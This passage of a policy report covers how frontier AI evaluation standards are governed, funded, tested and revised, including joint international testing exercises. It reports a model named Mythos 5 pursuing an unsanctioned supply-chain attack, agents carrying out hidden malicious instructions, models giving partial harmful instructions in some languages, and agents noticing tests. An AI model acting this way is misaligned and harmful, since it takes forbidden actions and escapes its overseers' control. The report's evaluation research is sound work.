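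Under Thomas's plan, a new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the existing independent ones. This should exclude people whom either group considers unqualified or partisan. But it also lets the industry members veto candidates who seem too strict, and over many years those vetoes could change the board as much as a few openly biased appointments would.

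Thomas's stronger safeguard is the supervisor's power to act if the board does not. The supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the answer was inadequate. For example, it might ask for a minimum standard of elicitation within six months. If developers proposed an empty standard, they would risk getting a clumsy one from officials, who know much less about what is practical. That risk would give developers a reason to write a workable standard themselves, but only if the supervisor had enough expertise to recognise an empty one.

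Thomas would also have the supervisor decide which companies count as frontier developers, because existing members could otherwise set the criteria to suit themselves. Safety staff from each company would sit on a joint committee that could go directly to the board, so someone who noticed a new danger could report it without waiting for their employer to raise it.

Thomas admits that an ordinary government agency could have many of the same features, since Congress could let it charge industry, hire outside normal pay scales and issue rules quickly. But he argues that Congress has repeatedly granted such freedoms to supervised private bodies and not to agencies. On pay, he estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so the entire $10 million annual budget of the US government's existing testing centre would pay for ten.

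### The authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies' current plan lacks the government supervisor that both Hassabis and Thomas wanted. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from anonymous sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies were proceeding without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

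*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority, whose name is provisional, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. ETV Bharat adds that the companies were still considering whether the authority should test models itself, and that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to run it.

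As of early December 2026, the authority appears to be only a plan. OpenAI has confirmed the project, but there is no reliable evidence for claims that it has already started.

Losing the supervisor changes the plan more than the shared FINRA label suggests. Thomas relies on the supervisor to approve rules, replace weak ones and punish a board that does not enforce them. Without one, the same companies would decide both how to test models and what counts as safe enough. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private bodies have often been good at technical coordination, as when American railways agreed on time zones and track gauges. They add that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules by making it look as if someone is already in charge.

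The authority could still be useful for narrow technical questions. Common formats for test logs, or a shared list of the tools testers used, would make results easier to compare, and the companies have little reason to get these wrong. In setting an acceptable level of biological uplift, however, the three companies would be deciding how much risk other people should bear, and they might lose billions of dollars by choosing a strict limit. They also could not bind a competitor that stayed out. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

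### The White House deadlines

Meta has joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in accepting the dates the White House announced on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments.

| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
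| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce when and how it will introduce technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt "minimum internal standards" for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies therefore seem to control both the minimum and the method, whereas California's experts want the state to set the minimum.

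Internal standards may still produce useful information. Six companies that write separate standards within two months will probably make different choices about elicitation, testing hours and stopping points. A committee could compare these standards and adopt the best parts if the companies published them. Otherwise, the public would have to rely on auditors to say whether each company had followed its own rules, and a company with weak rules could follow them easily.

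### Standards that evaluators write for themselves

Evaluators know from experience which restrictions make a test meaningless. For example, a developer might give them a model for only three days, withhold the model's reasoning, and insist on approving the final report. A team that had worked under such conditions would think to forbid them, while a committee might not. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has therefore written its own standard, AEF-1, on the access, independence and transparency that an outside evaluation needs.

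More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators made similar demands in a September 2026 letter, Jefferson Public Radio reports. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also want developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. Such standards do not specify which tests to run, so they should remain useful when models change. But a developer can refuse the terms and hire an evaluator who accepts less. A licensing authority could prevent this by making the terms a condition of every licence.

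Another proposal would grade audits with AI Assurance Levels, numbered from AAL-1 to AAL-4. These range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks using methods that should still work if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The proposal also calls for auditors to examine the whole organisation's risk management as well as individual models, and to draw much more on information the company has not published.

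The levels would help readers interpret a claim such as "an outside auditor found no significant uplift". It might mean only that a few testers with a chat window found nothing in two weeks, but it would be much stronger evidence after a year-long audit with access to internal records. A company that advertised itself as "audited" without giving the level would hide the most important part. But a high level cannot make up for a bad construct, since auditors could carefully verify how a company ran a laboratory task even if it was the wrong task to run.

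### Who pays the evaluators and who chooses them

Evaluators usually depend on the developers they assess for money, access or both. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between them as lopsided. According to CalMatters, a METR employee told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard from evaluators that they are careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

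Even an evaluator that charges nothing can depend on a developer. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of an OpenAI security incident used about $400,000 in credits for running models, which OpenAI provided free. If METR had refused the credits, it would probably have had to do a smaller investigation or find another donor.

Critics often compare this arrangement with that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for their ratings and could look for the agency that would give them the best one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Thomas proposes charging companies that provide computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law, so that no single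 developer could threaten the budget.

A common fund solves the problem of fees, but an evaluator still cannot test a model that the developer refuses to share. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want agreements to tie several years of funding to several years of access, including access to models that the developer uses only internally. A legal right of access would be safer, because developers could still decline to renew an agreement.

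Competition between evaluators can also let a dangerous model get a clean report, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 10% chance of missing the danger, independently of the others. If the developer can hire all five and publish only the most favourable report, the chance that it gets a clean one is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. If the state chooses one evaluator, the chance is 10%. California's experts suggest considering having the state assign evaluators. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would also help, and they could still choose specialists who suit a particular model.

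Rewarding a clean report can make this worse. Hadfield and Freedman describe an Ohio bill under which courts would presume, unless an opponent proved otherwise, that a developer took reasonable care if it had submitted to verification by a licensed organisation. This gives companies a good reason to accept verification, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Hadfield and Clark reply that competing regulators have a reason to expose a lenient one, and that officials can watch five or ten regulators more closely than 1,000 companies. Their argument is weaker if the regulators all benefit from low standards.

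Capture can also happen without a contract. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote in November that several safety groups privately agreed with a statement criticising Anthropic but would not sign it because they feared losing relationships or future funding. Outsiders cannot check his account, and he signed the statement himself, but the pressure he describes is plausible in a field where a few companies employ many of the specialists and control access to the models.

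These remedies work only if the government can check its delegates. Hadfield and Clark point to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes that the US aviation regulator's oversight was inadequate. Delegation can reduce the number of experts a government needs, but those who remain must be able to recognise a weak test. To check tests of biological uplift, the government needs at least a few people who have run laboratory trials and a few who can get the best performance from a new model, and it has to pay them enough to stay.

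## Testing and revising standards in use

A committee can learn some of what it missed by having people try a draft standard. Suppose the uplift committee still favours Task A, assembling a piece of DNA from a kit, and assumes that 25% of novices will finish it without a model. Before publishing the standard, it asks 12 novices to try the task without any AI. The newest kits make the task easy enough that 11 or 12 of them will probably finish. If the 25% figure were right, ten or more would finish in fewer than one in 20,000 such pilots, so the committee would discover in two weeks a mistake it had missed in discussion.

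### Trial, failure, revision, review

The committee can repeat this kind of check throughout the life of the standard:

1. Two or more teams apply the draft separately.
2. They record what goes wrong, and whether the fault lies with the model, the test or the wording.
3. The committee changes the text and repeats the part that failed.
4. It publishes the text with a date on which it expires or the committee must review it.

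The second step takes the most skill, because a broken test and a weak model both produce a low score. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Intercode, a published set of 79 hacking exercises. The instructions for one exercise referred to "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed because of this. In another, two models failed all ten of their attempts. The test computer could not reach an online file that opened normally in a browser.

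A keyword search suggested that faults in the test environment affected 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A stronger model might have found a way around the faults, so evaluators can't count these attempts as successes. They have to fix the faults and rerun the tests.

In their Notice & Comment post, Kiesling and Lee also mention clauses that make a rule's effect depend on a condition. The uplift committee could apply its threshold only once two laboratories have scored the same 50 recorded attempts and agreed on at least 45. It should not require the laboratories' trials to produce similar uplift, because with 150 people in each group, the results of two identical trials would differ by more than 5 percentage points about half the time by chance alone.

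### The joint testing exercises

The international network of government institutes has run the best-documented trials of AI testing methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found three published exercises, none after July 2025. Singapore and South Korea have since published a smaller test of their own.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | What they tested |
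|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 pilot | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers, several languages |
| February 2025, languages | Singapore, with some reruns by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Five kinds of harm in ten languages |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two main models, not named | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages |
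| July 2025, cybersecurity | UK, Australia, EU AI Office | Two open models, not named | 119 hacking exercises |
| June 2026, data leaks | Singapore, South Korea | Three models, not named | 12 everyday office and customer-service tasks |

The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for the second exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards usually worked slightly less well in other languages than in English. In languages including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning followed by partial harmful instructions. The institutes used a language model to judge the answers, but concluded that people still had to check its verdicts on mixed answers like these.

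The third exercise tested agents instead of chat. On average, the two main models behaved acceptably on 46% and 23% of the fraud and data-leak tasks. Singapore ran each task once per model and language, so the score for a single language is uncertain by up to about 8 percentage points either way.

Even a clear difference between languages can be misleading. Both models seemed better in Farsi than in English at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read. The Canadian team that checked the Farsi results suspected the models were just worse at carrying out those instructions. Tools failed more often in Farsi, and models that started a harmful task often couldn't finish it. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

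The 2026 test shows most clearly how much results depend on the laboratory. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes in Singapore and South Korea each wrote six scenarios, then each ran all 12 ten times per model. They used the same models, scoring criteria and automatic judge but built their testing software separately. The table shows how often a model completed a scenario fully correctly and fully safely.

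| Scenarios and model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's scenarios, Model A | 17% | 15% |
| Singapore's scenarios, Model B | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore's scenarios, Model C | 23% | 27% |
| South Korea's scenarios, Model A | 21% | 20% |
| South Korea's scenarios, Model B | 36% | 32% |
| South Korea's scenarios, Model C | 19% | 18% |

The two institutes' scores are within 5 points of each other in five of the six pairs and differ by 23 points in the sixth. There are also differences within some of the close pairs. On South Korea's scenarios, Model C met 90% of the correctness criteria in Singapore's runs but 74% in South Korea's. Singapore had stopped eight of its 60 runs at a limit of 60 steps and left them out of the average, while no run reached South Korea's limit of 150 messages. The institutes also used different tools and different ways of simulating a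 user, so they would have to change one choice at a time to find out which caused the 23-point gap.

Not every institute could have run such a check. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running models in any of the network's three exercises. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The automatic judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's Kiswahili speakers were therefore well placed to notice mistakes, but they had little control over the judges. The published records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise.

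### What the institutes changed

The institutes changed several methods from one test to the next.

| Problem | Change | Sign that it helped |
|---|---|---|
| People marking answers could see the automatic judge's verdict | The third exercise kept the verdicts on a separate sheet | None reported |
| Some answers were neither acceptable nor unacceptable | The second exercise added a "not applicable" label, and the 2026 test reported how often it came up | It exposed models that seemed safe only because they had failed early |
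| Artificial tools told agents that they were in a test | The 2026 test used copies of real tools and more realistic data | Agents openly mentioned a simulation in only one scenario |
| People and judges interpreted broad pass-or-fail rules differently | The 2026 test used 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task | People and judges agreed more often |

The last change has the best evidence. In the third exercise, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The criteria in the 2026 test were narrower, such as whether an email contained a password. People and the judge agreed on every criterion in 92% of a sample of about 36 of Singapore's runs. The sample is small, and the tasks and models were different, so the new criteria may not explain all of the improvement.

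The "not applicable" label turned out to be important. In one 2026 run, an agent had to summarise software issues and remove sensitive data, but it read only the issues' titles. The judge called this an "effective protective measure". A person marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never encountered the sensitive data. In South Korea's runs of its own scenarios, 19% of the safety criteria for Model C were not applicable, so its safety score covers only the remaining 81%.

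The recommendation by Vij and colleagues to run tests several times took longer to have an effect. The fraud and data-leak part of the third exercise again relied on a single run, although the cybersecurity part and the 2026 test used ten runs.

### From Singapore's toolkits to ISO/IEC 42119-8

Some of this experience may reach a formal standard through ISO/IEC 42119-8, Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* reports that the proposal builds on two domestic products, the AI Verify Toolkit and a starter kit for testing language-model applications. Singapore also runs the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which pairs companies that use generative AI with specialist testers. This kind of sandbox can reveal problems that testing the model alone would miss, such as a customer-service system retrieving the wrong document.

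The sandbox's influence on the proposal is hard to trace. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, as published by BSI, the British standards body, does not mention the sandbox. It cites the network's first two joint exercises, along with Singapore's testing software, Moonshot, and a British equivalent, Inspect, but does not explain which clauses the exercises influenced.

Enterprise Singapore publicised the proposal in April 2026, after the project had begun. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, a record from the German standards body DIN, gives the project's starting date as 12 September 2025 and assigns it to JWG 2, the joint testing group. In June 2026 ISO listed the project at stage 20.00, the start of the working-draft stage, and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. On ISO's usual schedules of 18 to 36 months, the project would finish between March 2027 and September 2028.

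The planned document, 42119-8, is a technical specification, a form ISO uses for subjects still developing. It will cover systems that take text and produce text, and explain how to combine benchmarking with red teaming. Like NIST's outline for a testing standard, the proposal leaves many details to evaluators, including the minimum number of prompts. Singapore and South Korea had agreed on scenarios, models and scoring criteria, far more than 42119-8 would settle, and still got different results for the same model, 58% and 35%.

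The scope also leaves little room for what the institutes have learned about agents' tools. The network's written guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), excludes agents too, so neither text is yet an obvious place to record the newest lessons.

### Know-how in shared code

Some lessons from using a standard are easier to pass on as software. A written standard might tell evaluators to stop an agent after a reasonable number of steps. One laboratory may count steps and another may count messages, even though a single step can produce several messages. If both laboratories use the same code, they will count the same way, even if nobody thought of the problem while drafting the standard.

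The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. Evaluators use it to set up tasks, run models, score the results and keep detailed logs. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, gave up its own system after a three-month trial of Inspect, which had features that would have taken months to build. METR also uses Inspect, as did South Korea in the 2026 test.

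AISI found that software for the tests themselves was not enough. Serious evaluators also need computers, safe places to run untrusted code and a way to manage their use of companies' models, and most teams work all this out from scratch without documenting it. The institute's Engineering Playbook, released in 2026, therefore describes five layers:

- Evaluate: the software that runs and scores tests.
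- Isolate: containment that matches the danger of the test.
- Connect: a system for controlling costs and recording requests to model providers.
- Run: the machines, data and computing power that researchers work with.
- Scale: methods for hosting the largest open models.

Evaluators can adopt one layer or all five, and the Playbook links to code where it exists. A small team could copy the containment system rather than learn from an accident why it needs one.

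Inspect has more than 240 contributors. Its popularity is evidence that it saves work, but not that it makes results more accurate. Shared code also spreads mistakes. Everyone who copied the faulty Intercode exercise would have asked models to open the same missing file. If Singapore and South Korea had used identical software, their scores would probably have agreed more closely, but the two countries would not have learned how much the setup affected the results. A committee could use shared code for routine tests and occasionally ask a second team to build a test from its written description alone.

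Code also leaves out the approaches its developers tried and rejected, which people can pass on if they work together. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), the UK and Canadian governments plan to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and to cooperate on security standards that work in both countries.

In October 2026 AISI turned to the wider question of how companies should develop advanced models. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* is part of a plan to work out good practice with industry before anyone writes formal standards. Companies could then try a method and drop it within months if it failed. But the companies with the most staff would have the most influence over what counts as good practice, so outside evaluators should take part in the trials too.

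### Four ways to keep a standard current

A committee that expects to revise its text can choose in advance which parts should be easy to change.

| Design | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | The general requirements planned for 42119-8 | Users can rely on it for years | Laboratories follow it but get different results |
| Frequently updated annex | A list of elicitation tools, updated as AISI updates its Playbook | New methods reach users quickly | A small change in method alters the verdict without enough scrutiny |
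| Expiry date | ISO's "publicly available specifications", which last at most six years | Someone has to decide whether to keep the text | It lapses before a replacement is ready |
| Separate catalogue of tests | The collection that accompanies Inspect | Evaluators can replace one test without reopening the standard | Whoever runs the catalogue controls what the standard means in practice |

Most ISO standards have a review date instead of an expiry date. The committee reviews an international standard at least every five years and a technical specification every three. If nobody does the review, a standard with a review date stays in force, while one with an expiry date lapses. An expiry date is therefore better for a test that would be worse than no test if left unreviewed, such as a task that every new model passes. A review date is safer for a basic requirement to use a control group.

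Even when a review starts early, users can wait a long time for the revised standard. ISO published its guide to evaluating the quality of AI systems in January 2024 and had marked it for revision by February 2026 (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC TS 25058:2024*, 2024). If the new version takes 18 to 36 months from then, users will have the old one until at least the second half of 2027. The 42119-8 proposal refers to this guide, so changes in one may require changes in the other.

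The uplift committee could combine all four designs. It could keep its definition of uplift in a fixed text with a five-year review, put elicitation methods in an annex that the threshold group must approve, and choose laboratory tasks from a catalogue. Each task could expire after a year unless a new pilot showed it still worked. The drafting-lag calculation suggests a similar lifetime for software tasks.

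Some events should trigger a review before the scheduled date. The committee could name these in advance, such as 80% of novices in a control group finishing the task, two laboratories getting clearly different results for the same model, or a serious incident. In October, AISI published an investigation of why a model called Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that others rely on. The committee should not have to wait three years to account for such a case in a standard for containing models during tests.

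### The cost of frequent changes

Frequent changes to the tasks make it harder to compare models over time. Suppose Model X scored 60% on last year's tasks and Model Y scores 55% on this year's. If Model X gets only 40% on the new tasks, Model Y is better despite its lower score. Evaluators can check this by retesting some older models after each revision, if the developers still make them available.

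Scores can also change meaning when the tests stay the same. The first version of MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark graded models by comparing their rate of unacceptable answers with the rates of several reference models. If the next version used safer reference models, an unchanged model could get a lower grade. Relative grades help buyers who want to know which model is best today, but a regulator who wants to know whether models are becoming safer also needs the raw rate.

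NIST researchers test programs that generate deepfakes against programs that detect them, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). The test gets harder as the generators improve, so nobody has to write new examples by hand. But unless the researchers keep some old versions of both, a falling detection score could mean either worse detectors or better generators.

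Revisions also take up a larger share of a small evaluator's staff time. If each update takes six person-weeks to install, check and run on older models, and updates arrive every three months, an evaluator with two employees would spend about a quarter of its staff time on them, while one with 40 would spend about 1%. The smaller evaluator may have to keep using an old version or stop doing evaluations.

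Adan and colleagues found that all 12 African evaluation projects they studied ran on time-limited resources. One benchmark team combined short-term support from five sources, each with its own application. If a standard changed after that support ended, the team might be unable to run its test again. A committee could reduce this problem by publishing updates once a year, supplying working code, and paying for small evaluators to retest older models. It could still correct urgent errors, such as a wrong file name, immediately.

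Committees have limited time for revisions. Jesse Dunietz, who works on AI standards at NIST, told an audience in May 2026 that the standards community had barely worked out how to evaluate older predictive systems, which remain in wide use. Updating an annex takes time that the same few experts could use to work on a missing standard.

### Whether feedback has improved a standard

There is good evidence that feedback has changed testing methods, and some that it has improved them. The evidence that feedback has improved standards is much weaker. Singapore's proposal draws on the joint exercises, but evaluators have not yet had a finished version to use. ISO's record for the guide it is revising does not show whether users' experience prompted the revision. STREAM provides no evidence either, because its follow-up covered only earlier reports.

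A committee could test a revision by giving four laboratories the old text and another four the new one, having all eight evaluate the same model, and comparing the spread of scores in each group. With so few laboratories, the spread under the new text would have to be about a third of that under the old before the committee could be reasonably confident that the revision had helped. Scores could also be close because all four laboratories had made the same mistake, so the model should have a few known weaknesses for them to find.
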